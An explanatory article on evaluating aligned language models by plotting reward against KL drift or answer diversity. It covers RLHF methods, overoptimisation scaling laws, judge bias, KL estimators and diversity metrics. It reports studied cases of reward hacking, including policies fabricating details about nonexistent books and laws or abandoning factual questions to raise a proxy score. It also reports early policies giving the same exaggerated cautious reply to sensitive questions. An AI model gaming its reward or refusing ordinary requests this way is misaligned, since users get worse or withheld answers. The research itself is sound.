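# Comparing aligned language models by the trade-off between reward and diversity

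## Why aligned models are compared on two axes

Engineers usually use "alignment" to mean further training a language model so that its answers suit the people who use it. Developers collect judgements about which of two answers people prefer, then train the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. This usually improves the answers, but it also moves the model away from the original and makes its answers to any single prompt more alike. Researchers who compare alignment methods therefore often plot answer quality on one axis and, on the other, either how far the model has moved or how varied its answers still are.

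### From a base model to an aligned one

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) after a given stretch of text. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. For any one prompt, the model therefore defines a distribution over answers, and the reply a user sees is one draw from it. Papers write this distribution as π(y | x), the probability of answer y given prompt x, and call it a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. In an example from *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a model asked repeatedly where to take a summer trip in the US may suggest many different places before alignment, but often settles on one afterward.

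Developers first set the model's probabilities by pretraining it to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting base model is fluent but a poor assistant. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a base model given a question about the capital of France may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the next-token training on prompts paired with good answers, until the model answers instead of extending the pattern. The SFT model usually serves as the reference model, the fixed point from which researchers measure drift.

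Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that ideal answers take a lot of work to write, and that people often find it much easier to compare two answers. A reward model is a second network that turns such comparisons into a score. It outputs one number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. Developers fit it so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people choose one answer over the other. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0 means that people are equally likely to choose either answer, and a gap of 1 means that they choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. Because only the gaps matter, adding 5 to every score would change no prediction, and the zero point of a reward axis is arbitrary.

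The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more probable. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Proximal policy optimization (PPO), one of the most widely used RLHF algorithms, limits how much a single update can change the probabilities. It also trains an extra network to predict the reward, and treats an answer as good only if its reward exceeds the prediction. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which replaces the extra network by drawing a group of answers to the same prompt and comparing each one's reward with the group's average. In mathematics or coding, a program that checks the result can replace the reward model.

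Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model without a separate reward model or sampling. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train directly on preference pairs by raising the probability of the preferred answer against that of the rejected one, with each measured relative to its probability under the reference model.

Best-of-N does not change the model's parameters. It draws N answers from the reference model, scores them and returns the one with the highest reward, so each reply takes as much computing as N answers. It still gives some answers more often than the reference model would, so *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) treats it as a policy with its own drift from that model.

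### The shared objective

PPO, GRPO and DPO, in their standard forms, all aim to make the same quantity as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the expected reward, the average score of the answers that the trained model π gives to prompts from a set D. The second penalizes drift from the reference model π_ref, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and averaged over the same prompts. To estimate the divergence, one draws answers from the trained model, divides each answer's probability under the trained model by its probability under the reference model, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and large when the trained model often gives answers that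 the reference model would almost never give. The coefficient β is the minimum gain in reward that justifies one more unit of drift, so at β = 0.1 the reward must rise by at least 0.1.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, so the scores mean less the further the policy wanders. And without the penalty the policy may collapse onto single high-reward answers. According to Lambert, most RLHF still uses it, but many developers of reasoning models have removed it, partly because their reward functions are less open to exploitation. (The objective also has an exact solution, from which one can compute the best reward attainable at each level of drift.)

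### Entropy and temperature

Entropy is calculated from a single distribution, whereas drift is a distance from another model. Entropy is the sum of −p ln p over all answers, where p is an answer's probability, and it is high when the probability is spread out. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The entropy is then 0.90. A model that always answered A would have an entropy of 0, and one that gave each answer a third of the time would have an entropy of 1.10, the maximum for three answers.

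Sampling temperature, written T, is a setting that anyone running the model can change after training. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. For the three answers this gives, in rounded figures:

| Temperature | A | B | C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 1.04 |

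Raising the temperature T flattens the distribution. Lowering it sharpens the distribution until, as T approaches 0, the model always gives its most probable answer. Real systems apply temperature to each next token rather than to whole answers, and the two methods are equivalent only when an answer is one token long.

### Why one score is not enough

One method may earn a higher average reward than another only because it has drifted further from the reference model, in which case the other method might have matched it with a smaller β. The extra reward may also not reflect better answers, because a learned reward is a proxy for what people want. Lambert describes how, under too much optimisation, the proxy keeps rising while true quality improves for a while and then declines. Models come to write long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, or to repeat rare tokens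 that happen to trigger a quirk in the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues say that a slightly higher reward at a much higher KL is not necessarily an improvement.

A method can also gain reward by training a model to repeat one safe answer. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report that many of their early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to every remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They attribute this to too much optimisation for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A harmlessness score alone would probably have missed the problem, since each of those replies is harmless.

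The KL penalty is meant partly to prevent such repetition, but it preserves variety only indirectly. In the three-answer example, a model that always answers A has no variety but a drift of just 0.51, while a model that always answers C is equally repetitive and has a drift of 2.30. A model that gives each answer a third of the time has a drift of 0.24 and is more varied than the reference model. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) makes the general point that a policy can satisfy the RLHF objective by concentrating on a narrow set of high-reward answers close to the reference model, because nothing in the objective requires it to cover the full range of acceptable answers.

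Experiments support this, at least for small models. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested several values of β on a model with half a billion parameters. On the PantryPlan task, the strongest penalty kept the diversity score at 0.931, close to the initial model's 0.91, and the model solved 82.5% of problems within eight attempts. On the MathIR task, the same β left diversity at 0.099, and the model solved only 20.7% of problems. Another method, which rehearses solutions found earlier in training, solved 81.6% there, with even lower diversity (0.039). Staying close to the reference model seems to preserve variety where the reference model already had plenty, and how much correctness is lost depends on the task. Drift and diversity therefore need to be measured separately.

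### Who loses when answers grow alike

The loss of diversity is easiest to measure when a model attempts a hard problem many times and any answer that passes a check is kept. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a coding model fixed 15.9% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite, a set of software problems, with one attempt each, and 56% with 250 attempts. Extra attempts help only if they differ. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model that ranks higher on pass@1 can rank lower when k is larger. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run on a 14-billion-parameter model that raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633.

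The reversal does not always occur. In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics in two ways, with GRPO and by fine-tuning on the model's own shortest correct solutions. GRPO did clearly better at pass@1, although the wording of its correct solutions was 15% less varied. Neither method did consistently better at 8 or 32 attempts. Some of the loss also looks avoidable. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) presents a hybrid that adopts only a few of the reinforcement-learned model's choices. The hybrid solved 18.98% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 19.77% for the full reinforcement-learned model, but it solved more problems than that model within 256 attempts.

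Low diversity is a more obvious problem for writers, because someone who asks for ten plots has little use for ten versions of the same one. Wang and colleagues list problems such as formulaic language, reduced creativity and a narrower range of ideas when people brainstorm with a model. Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026), in *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, call diversity essential in story generation, whereas quality comes first in summarisation, where straying from the source for the sake of variety makes a summary worse.

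Diversity also matters to anyone who wants a model to represent several opinions, because RLHF tends to concentrate answers to survey questions on a few options, according to studies that *PERSPECTRA* (2026) reviews. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, separate three aims: presenting the range of views that people hold, adopting one specified view faithfully, and matching the distribution of answers in a population. A model that always gives the same answer fails to present a range of views or match a divided population, but so would a model that varied its opinions at random, so diversity alone is not enough.

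### Dominance and the frontier

A novelist and a summariser would weigh quality against variety differently, so no fixed formula can merge the two into one ranking that suits both. Pareto dominance is the part of the ranking on which they can agree. One result dominates another if it is at least as good on every axis and better on at least one. Take four invented models:

| Model | Average reward | Distinct answers in ten draws |
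|---|---|---|
| P | 7.5 | 2 |
| Q | 6.0 | 5 |
| R | 5.5 | 4 |
| S | 3.0 | 8 |

Q dominates R because it has higher reward and more diversity, so nobody who cares only about these two things should choose R. In every other pair, neither result dominates the other. P has more than twice the reward of S but a quarter of its diversity, so which is better depends on the job. The empirical frontier consists of the results that no other tested result dominates, here P, Q and S. It depends on which models were tested. If Q had not been tested, R would be on the frontier too. When the second axis shows drift instead of diversity, lower values are better.

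### Three plots with one name

Authors speak of a "Pareto frontier" for three different plots, and only reward against KL and quality against diversity are the subject here.

A plot of reward against KL shows how much reward a method achieves at each level of drift from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues drew one for a model that writes film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They made 22 training runs at different settings, measured reward and KL every 100 steps, and found that DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL, even when PPO had access to the true reward. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) still uses this kind of plot, training with each method at a range of β values to trace the curves. The plot requires a reference model because KL is measured from it.

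A plot of quality against diversity needs no reference model, so it can compare models of different origins. Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers per prompt from Llama-3-8B and from its aligned version. The base model's answers fell into 8.13 groups of distinct meaning on average, with a mean reward of 1.28. The aligned model's answers fell into 2.58 groups but had a mean reward of 7.62, so neither model is better on both axes. A model that has drifted little from its reference model can still do badly on this plot, as the model that always answers A would.

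The remaining plot sets one reward against another, most often helpfulness against harmlessness. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) traces this curve by training models with five weightings of the two goals, from 0.2 to 0.8. The curve shows how a method balances two things people want from an answer. It doesn't measure drift or variety, so a model at its best point could still give every user the same reply.

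## Choosing the measures of quality and of drift

A plot of reward against KL needs one measure of quality and one of drift. Quality can be measured with the score that training maximised, a separate score or a judge, and these can rank the same methods differently. KL, the measure of drift, has an exact definition, but nobody can compute it exactly for two ordinary language models, so published values are estimates.

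### Proxy reward, gold reward and win rate

Proxy reward is the learned score that a method optimises. Every training run records it, so reporting it takes no extra work. It shows how well an algorithm raises a given score at a given drift, but it can't show whether the answers improved, because training pushes the score up whether or not they do.

Gold reward is the score researchers treat as the true standard when they evaluate a trained policy. It usually comes from a larger reward model that wasn't used in training, so it can reveal when a policy exploits the proxy's mistakes, unless the gold model makes the same ones. Two reward models with similar training may well share some mistakes.

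Win rate is the share of prompts on which a human or model judge prefers the evaluated model's answer to a fixed opponent's. It is easy to understand, but it ignores how much better or worse each answer is. A model that is slightly better than its opponent on 90% of prompts and far worse on the other 10% has a win rate of 90%.

### The 2022 experiment on over-optimisation

Researchers knew early on that proxy reward can rise while quality falls, but measuring the effect with human labels would have been very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised a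 policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-N, and tracked the gold score as the policy drifted. They set the initial policy's average score to zero.

With both methods, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas fit the gold curves well if one measures distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence:

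$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, a sets how fast the gold score climbs at first, and b sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b, which is twice the distance and so four times the KL. For reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak, so the decline is slower. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, a KL of about 6 nats (the unit of KL under natural logarithms), and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

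Larger proxies gave higher peak gold scores. More preference data helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

Gao and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between the curves. If the proxy equals the gold score plus random noise, then answers with high proxy scores are partly those whose noise happened to be high. Under their assumptions, selecting these answers slows the rise in gold reward but can't reverse it. They attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to the policy producing answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. A proxy might learn that longer answers are better, which could hold throughout its training data but not for answers five times as long.

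In the same experiment, reinforcement learning drifted much further in KL than best-of-N before reaching the same gold score, and much further before over-optimising. Best-of-N only selects among answers sampled from the initial policy, so its KL grows roughly with the logarithm of N. Each reinforcement learning update builds on the last, and without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that drift may be unrelated to reward. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare how much optimisation different methods have applied. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

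KL is still a good measure of drift, so a plot can show that best-of-N gets more reward per nat. But two methods at 8 nats may not be equally over-optimised, and a KL limit that is safe for one may not be safe for the other.

At a given KL, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score but made no measurable difference to the gold score. Its effect on gold reward was like stopping the run early. A plot of proxy reward against KL would therefore have shown an improvement that was absent from the gold reward. The researchers warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings, which were mostly defaults. They also note that their design leaves out any gap between the gold model's labels and what people want.

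### What later experiments added

The reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward. The typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL. So leaving out the separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization.

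The amount of preference data now has a clearer role. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Their theory bounds the gain in gold reward by a multiple of

$$\sqrt{\min\{K,\ \log M\}}$$

where K is the drift allowed and M is the number of comparisons (leaving out a factor for how far data on one prompt helps with another). Once K exceeds log M, more drift buys nothing. In the experiments, the peak gold reward closely followed the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy this form explained 99.2% of the variation, though log M without the root did almost as well, at 99.0%. Multiplying the data by ten therefore justifies only a fixed extra amount of drift. Two papers whose proxies learned from very different amounts of data should expect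 peaks in different places, even with identical algorithms. The experiments used best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled answers, so the law still needs a test with trained policies.

Even early optimisation can lower the gold reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports cases in which it fell from the start of best-of-N. Over-optimisation in general was worse when the proxy was trained on noisy labels or less data. More data doesn't rule out an immediate fall, though, because the paper suggests that the errors of a proxy trained on a large dataset may appear early.

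At the other extreme, gold reward may never fall much. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama models with a KL penalty against proxies from the same families. Gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing, which they attribute to the penalty. This fits the 2022 result if the penalty stopped their runs near the top of the curve. In an exploratory run with a weaker penalty, gold reward did fall, by 0.067 standard deviations.

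Even when gold reward only plateaus, an axis showing proxy reward is still badly inflated. Wang, Du and colleagues expressed both rewards in standard deviations and calculated the share of the proxy gain that was not matched by a gain in gold reward. By the end of training, this share was between 41% and 66%, depending on the pairing of policy and proxy. In one run it rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. Two policies can also earn proxy reward in opposite ways. Policies trained against the Qwen proxy invented details about nonexistent books, laws and companies in 97–100% of tests, up from 83–95% before training. Those trained against the Llama proxy mostly stopped answering factual questions, leaving 67% unanswered in one case and 98% in the other.

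*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a KL penalty limits the damage a bad proxy can do but doesn't repair the proxy. A comparison of methods therefore needs a gold score even if every method has the same KL penalty, and the gold score needs checking too. Wang, Du and colleagues averaged two gold models, which agreed with each other on 91.4% of test pairs, and compared the average with two judges from an unrelated family. The judges agreed with it on about 86% of pairs, which is probably enough to detect a large difference between methods but not a small one.

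### What moves a win rate

Random mistakes by the judge pull every win rate towards 50%, so a weak judge can make a large difference between models look small. Suppose that one model's answers are better on 90% of prompts, and that the judge is right 70% of the time. The judge will then prefer that model on only 66% of prompts (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3).

A model judge's agreement with humans can also depend on how it is asked to compare answers. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* compares several model judges with human preferences. On harmlessness, when GPT-4 scored each answer separately, the higher score matched the human choice in 79% of pairs. When it saw both answers and picked one, it matched the human choice in only 56%, averaged over both orders of the answers. A judge that always picked the first answer would average 50%, so 56% is very poor. Researchers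 who use pairwise judgements should run each pair in both orders and report how often the order changes the verdict.

Judges may also be biased towards certain models. Wang, Du and colleagues found that reward models scored answers from their own model family about 0.1 standard deviations too high relative to answers from other families. This bias largely cancels out if every method starts from the same model, but it can distort a comparison between models of different origins. The worst judge is the model that supplied the training reward, because the win rate then becomes another proxy reward.

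The choice of opponent determines which differences are visible. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two models with true rewards of 3 and 4 win 95.3% and 98.2% of the time against an opponent with a reward of 0, so the gap looks trivial. Against an opponent with a reward of 3.5, they win 38% and 62% of the time. Many papers use the initial model as the opponent, which is convenient but leaves the win rates of strong methods bunched near 100%. A curve of win rate against KL can therefore flatten while the answers are still improving.

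Two models' win rates against a common opponent are also not enough to calculate how often one would beat the other. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* reports that PPO beat the initial model on 80.9% of prompts and a modified version of PPO beat it on 88.4%. If the Bradley–Terry model held for whole language models, the modified version would beat PPO 64% of the time, but it won 58.5% in the direct comparison.

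Preferences can even run in a circle. Suppose a judge ranks three models on three prompts:

| Prompt | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

A ranking by win rate can depend on the opponent. Suppose method A beats method B on two of three prompts, B beats method C on two, and C beats A on two. If A is the fixed opponent, C has a win rate of 67% and B only 33%, yet B beats C when the two are compared directly. This can happen even if the judge is consistent on each prompt, because the cycle appears only in the totals. Two remedies are to use several opponents or to compare the leading methods directly.

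Judges and reward models often favour longer answers. In the most extreme case that Wang, Du and colleagues describe, answers grew from 218 to 847 tokens during training. Length was associated with about 30% of the proxy gain that gold reward did not support, though this is only a correlation. Some benchmarks now report a length-controlled win rate, a statistical estimate of what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long. Reporting average lengths also helps. On one benchmark in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, the paper's own method scored highest with answers only 1% longer than the initial model's, while a rival's answers had grown by 18%, so greater length can't explain the method's lead.

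However, correcting for length doesn't remove over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested a length correction in the training objective. The correction changed the curve of win rate against KL, but the win rate still fell at high KL, and the correction may have made the fall worse.

### Estimating KL from samples

The exact KL divergence is a sum over every possible answer, and there are infinitely many, so researchers estimate it from a sample of the trained model's answers. Write r for the ratio π_ref(y)/π(y), the reference model's probability for an answer divided by the trained model's. Three formulas are in common use, known as K1, K2 and K3:

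$$K_1 = -\log r \qquad\quad K_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log r)^2 \qquad\quad K_3 = r - 1 - \log r$$

K1 is the definition of KL applied to one sample. It is unbiased, meaning its average over many samples is the true value, but it is negative whenever the sampled answer is more likely under the reference model. K2 is never negative, but it is biased. K3 adds r − 1 to K1. This term averages to zero, so K3 is also unbiased, and it is never negative.

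A small calculation shows how they differ. The reference model from the earlier example gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. One trained model has drifted slightly, to 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and another has drifted a long way, to 0.98, 0.019 and 0.001. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of a single sample.

| Estimator | Small drift (true KL 0.028): mean | Spread | Large drift (true KL 0.424): mean | Spread |
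|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.028 | 0.22 | 0.424 | 0.47 |
| K2 | 0.024 | 0.05 | 0.201 | 0.60 |
| K3 | 0.028 | 0.06 | 0.424 | 3.39 |

When the drift is small, K3 is by far the best, and K1 would need about twelve times as many samples to match it. When the drift is large, K3 needs about fifty times as many samples as K1 because of answer C, which the trained model gives once in a thousand draws. C's ratio r is 100, so a single appearance dominates the estimate, and an estimate from draws that don't include C is too low. K2 underestimates the large drift by more than half.

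This explains an apparent conflict between two papers. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, say that practitioners often prefer K3 for its lower variance. They apply it to single tokens, where the two models usually differ little. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, tested K3 on whole answers from a film-review model that had drifted by 6.76 nats. With one sample per prompt, K1 gave 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.16, while K3 gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. Amini and colleagues attribute K3's bias to numerical instability in computing the ratio.

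Amini and colleagues also propose a better estimator. At each position in a sampled answer, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, but K1 uses only the probability of the token that was drawn. Their estimator uses all the probabilities to compute the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions at each position, then adds up the results. Statisticians call this Rao–Blackwellization. The estimate is unbiased and never negative, and its variance is at most that of K1. In the film-review test, the standard deviation fell from 0.16 to 0.11, so about half as many samples would give the same precision. The extra arithmetic is modest compared with the computation needed to generate the answers. However, the method requires the full distribution from both models, and *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) notes that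 sampled estimators are used because vocabularies are large.

For a published comparison, the Rao–Blackwellized estimator is the natural choice, with K1 as the fallback. Every method needs the same estimator, applied to fresh answers from its own final policy, because the formulas are averages over the trained model's own output. According to PyTorch's documentation for its K3 function, tokens from any other source still give a non-negative number, but that number no longer estimates either KL divergence. DPO, for example, trains on stored answers that the model being trained did not write, so probability ratios on those answers don't give that model's reverse KL.

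### Why the same β can mean different penalties

Training algorithms also use these formulas for the KL penalty, where it matters whether the formula moves the model in the right direction. An unbiased estimate of the KL can still give a biased gradient. Shah and colleagues trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics with K1 and K3, putting each either in the reward or in the loss, the function that the training software differentiates.

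| Formula and place | Direction of the push | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Unbiased | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Biased (averages to zero) | Unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| K3 in the loss | Biased | Stable |

With K1 in the loss, the penalty has no effect on average, whatever the value of β. According to *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), K3 in the loss gives the gradient of a forward KL penalty, while K2 gives the correct reverse KL gradient even though it estimates the KL value incorrectly. GRPO and DeepSeekMath use K3, and the reasoning model Kimi k1.5 uses K2.

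Two papers that both report β = 0.05 may therefore have applied quite different penalties, so a plot should show measured KL rather than β. The choice of estimator can also move a method's curve. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with a K1-style penalty and 18 with their own estimator, over the same range of β. The models trained with their estimator accounted for 76% of the points on the combined frontier. Part of a reported gap between two algorithms might thus come from differences in how their code handles the penalty.

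### Whole answers and single tokens

The KL of a whole answer is the sum of the KL at each token, given the text so far, so longer answers accumulate more of it. If a model differs from its reference by an average of 0.02 nats per token, an answer of 218 tokens has a KL of 4.4 nats and one of 847 tokens has a KL of 16.9, using the lengths from the extreme case above. A policy could therefore nearly quadruple its measured drift just by writing more.

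Some authors divide by length and report KL per token, which can reverse a ranking:

| Model | KL per token | Answer length | KL per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.02 | 200 tokens | 4 nats |
| Y | 0.01 | 800 tokens | 8 nats |

Y has drifted less per token but twice as much per answer. The standard objective penalizes the KL of whole answers, so the per-answer figure is the one to plot against reward. Reporting the per-token figure as well helps show whether a model has changed how it writes or mainly how much it writes. A paper that gives only one of these figures should also give the average answer length, so that readers can estimate the other.

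A cap on answer length also limits the total KL. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* caps summaries at 64 tokens and dialogue answers at 256, so a KL of 5 nats means something different on the two tasks. KL values from different papers are therefore rarely comparable unless the prompts, length limit and reference model all match.

### Equal drift, unequal variety

KL does not measure diversity. In the three-answer example, the model that always answers A ("Narrow" in the table) has a drift of 0.51, and a far more varied policy can have exactly the same drift:

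| Policy | A | B | C | KL from reference | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Narrow | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Broad | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 1.05 |

Their drift can be equal because KL combines two quantities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \underbrace{-\sum_y \pi(y)\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}_{\text{how unusual the answers are for the reference}} \;-\; \underbrace{H(\pi)}_{\text{entropy}}$$

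The narrow policy scores 0.51 on the first term and 0 on the second. The broad policy scores 1.56 and 1.05.

Reverse KL penalizes lost answers particularly lightly. If a policy stops giving answer C and redistributes C's probability to A and B in proportion to their existing probabilities, the reverse KL is only 0.11. The forward KL, which averages over the reference model's answers, is infinite, because the reference model sometimes gives C and the policy never does. Forward KL is therefore useful for detecting missing answers, but it still measures distance from the reference model and cannot replace a diversity metric.

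### A drift axis with two meanings

*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* shows how the choice of reference can undermine a plot. Its method, dual-regularized advantage regression (DAR), penalizes drift from two models at once: the initial model π₀, and the current policy π_t, a copy of the model that training keeps updating. The penalty is a weighted sum:

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)$$

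The paper proves that this is equivalent, up to a constant, to penalizing drift from a single blend of the two models. Its plots of reward against KL show this interpolated KL for DAR, with α = 0.1. The rival methods have only the initial model as a reference, so their points presumably show ordinary KL from π₀.

With α = 0.1, drift from the initial model counts for only a tenth of its value. Suppose a DAR policy is 10 nats from the initial model and 0.5 nats from the current policy. The weighted sum is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45 nats, and the KL from the blended model is at most that. A GRPO policy that had drifted just as far would appear at 10 nats. Because the current policy is updated during training, the distance from it can stay small however far the model drifts from the initial one.

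The paper concludes that DAR earns higher reward with less KL, but the plots can't support the claim about KL. DAR's points may be further left only because its horizontal axis has a different scale. This doesn't affect the vertical positions, so DAR still has the higher peak reward on two of the three tasks. That reward is a proxy, since it comes from the same Qwen model that supplied the training signal, but separate win rates judged by GPT-4-Turbo also favour DAR. Measuring every method's KL from the initial model would show whether DAR's is lower, and would require only sampling from the trained models again.

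## Measuring how diverse the outputs are

Every diversity measure takes a set of answers and returns a number. Some measures count new words as a difference, while others count new meanings, contradictions or useful alternatives. The choice of measure matters because preference training can make the wording of answers more varied while making their content less varied.

### One prompt or many

Per-input diversity is how much several answers to the same prompt differ. To measure it, researchers sample k answers to each prompt, score each set for diversity, and average the scores over the prompts. Across-input diversity is how much answers to different prompts differ. To measure it, researchers take a single answer to each prompt, pool the answers, and score the pool once.

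A model that always gives the same answer to a given prompt has a per-input diversity of zero, but its across-input diversity can be high because the prompts differ. Per-input diversity matters to someone who asks for ten story plots, and it is the measure usually graphed against quality. Across-input diversity is better for detecting a style that the model uses whatever the prompt, such as turning every reply into a list.

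### Measures of wording

Suppose two models each give four answers to a request for a holiday destination:

- Places: "Go to Maine", "Go to Utah", "Go to Ohio", "Go to Iowa"
- Wordings: "Go to Maine", "Try visiting Maine", "Maine is lovely", "Consider Maine first"

The simplest measure counts distinct n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens, and divides by the total number. For single words, Places has 6 distinct out of 12, or 0.50, and Wordings has 9 out of 12, or 0.75. This ratio falls as answers get longer, since any writer starts to reuse words. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) tries to correct for that:

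$$\mathrm{EAD}_n = \frac{U}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{L}\right]}$$

U is the number of distinct n-grams, L is the total number of n-grams, and V is the vocabulary size. The denominator is the number of distinct items expected from L random draws from V equally likely ones. Researchers usually average the result over n from 1 to 5.

EAD's correction for length is weak. For 16 stories of 700 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the denominator is about 10,600 instead of 11,200, or about 5% less. Real text repeats common words far sooner than random draws from the vocabulary would, so long answers can still score lower than short ones. EAD also pools all the text, so a model that repeats itself within a single answer gets a low score even if its answers are very different from each other.

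Self-BLEU comes from BLEU, a score for machine translation that measures how many of a text's n-grams also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU treats each answer in turn as the text and the other answers as the references, then averages:

$$\text{Self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{BLEU}\big(y_i,\ \{y_j : j \neq i\}\big)$$

A high Self-BLEU means low diversity. In Places, two of each answer's three words and one of its two word pairs occur elsewhere in the set. BLEU combines these shares with a geometric mean, which gives 0.58 when only single words and pairs are counted. In Wordings, no pair occurs twice, so the score is 0. Self-BLEU rises with the number of answers because each answer has more references to match.

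By both measures Wordings is the more diverse set, although a traveller would learn about only one place from it.

### Measures of meaning

The most common measure of meaning uses a sentence-embedding model such as Sentence-BERT (SBERT), which turns a text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The diversity score is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers:

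$$D_{\text{SBERT}} = 1-\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

Two stories written for the same prompt share a subject, so an embedding can place them close together even if their plots differ. The diversity score also doesn't measure quality, so a set of incoherent answers can still get a high score.

A natural language inference (NLI) classifier estimates whether one text implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. For each pair of answers one subtracts the probability of contradiction from the probability of implication, averages over both orders to get s, and computes

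$$D_{\text{NLI}} = 1-\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}s_{ij}$$

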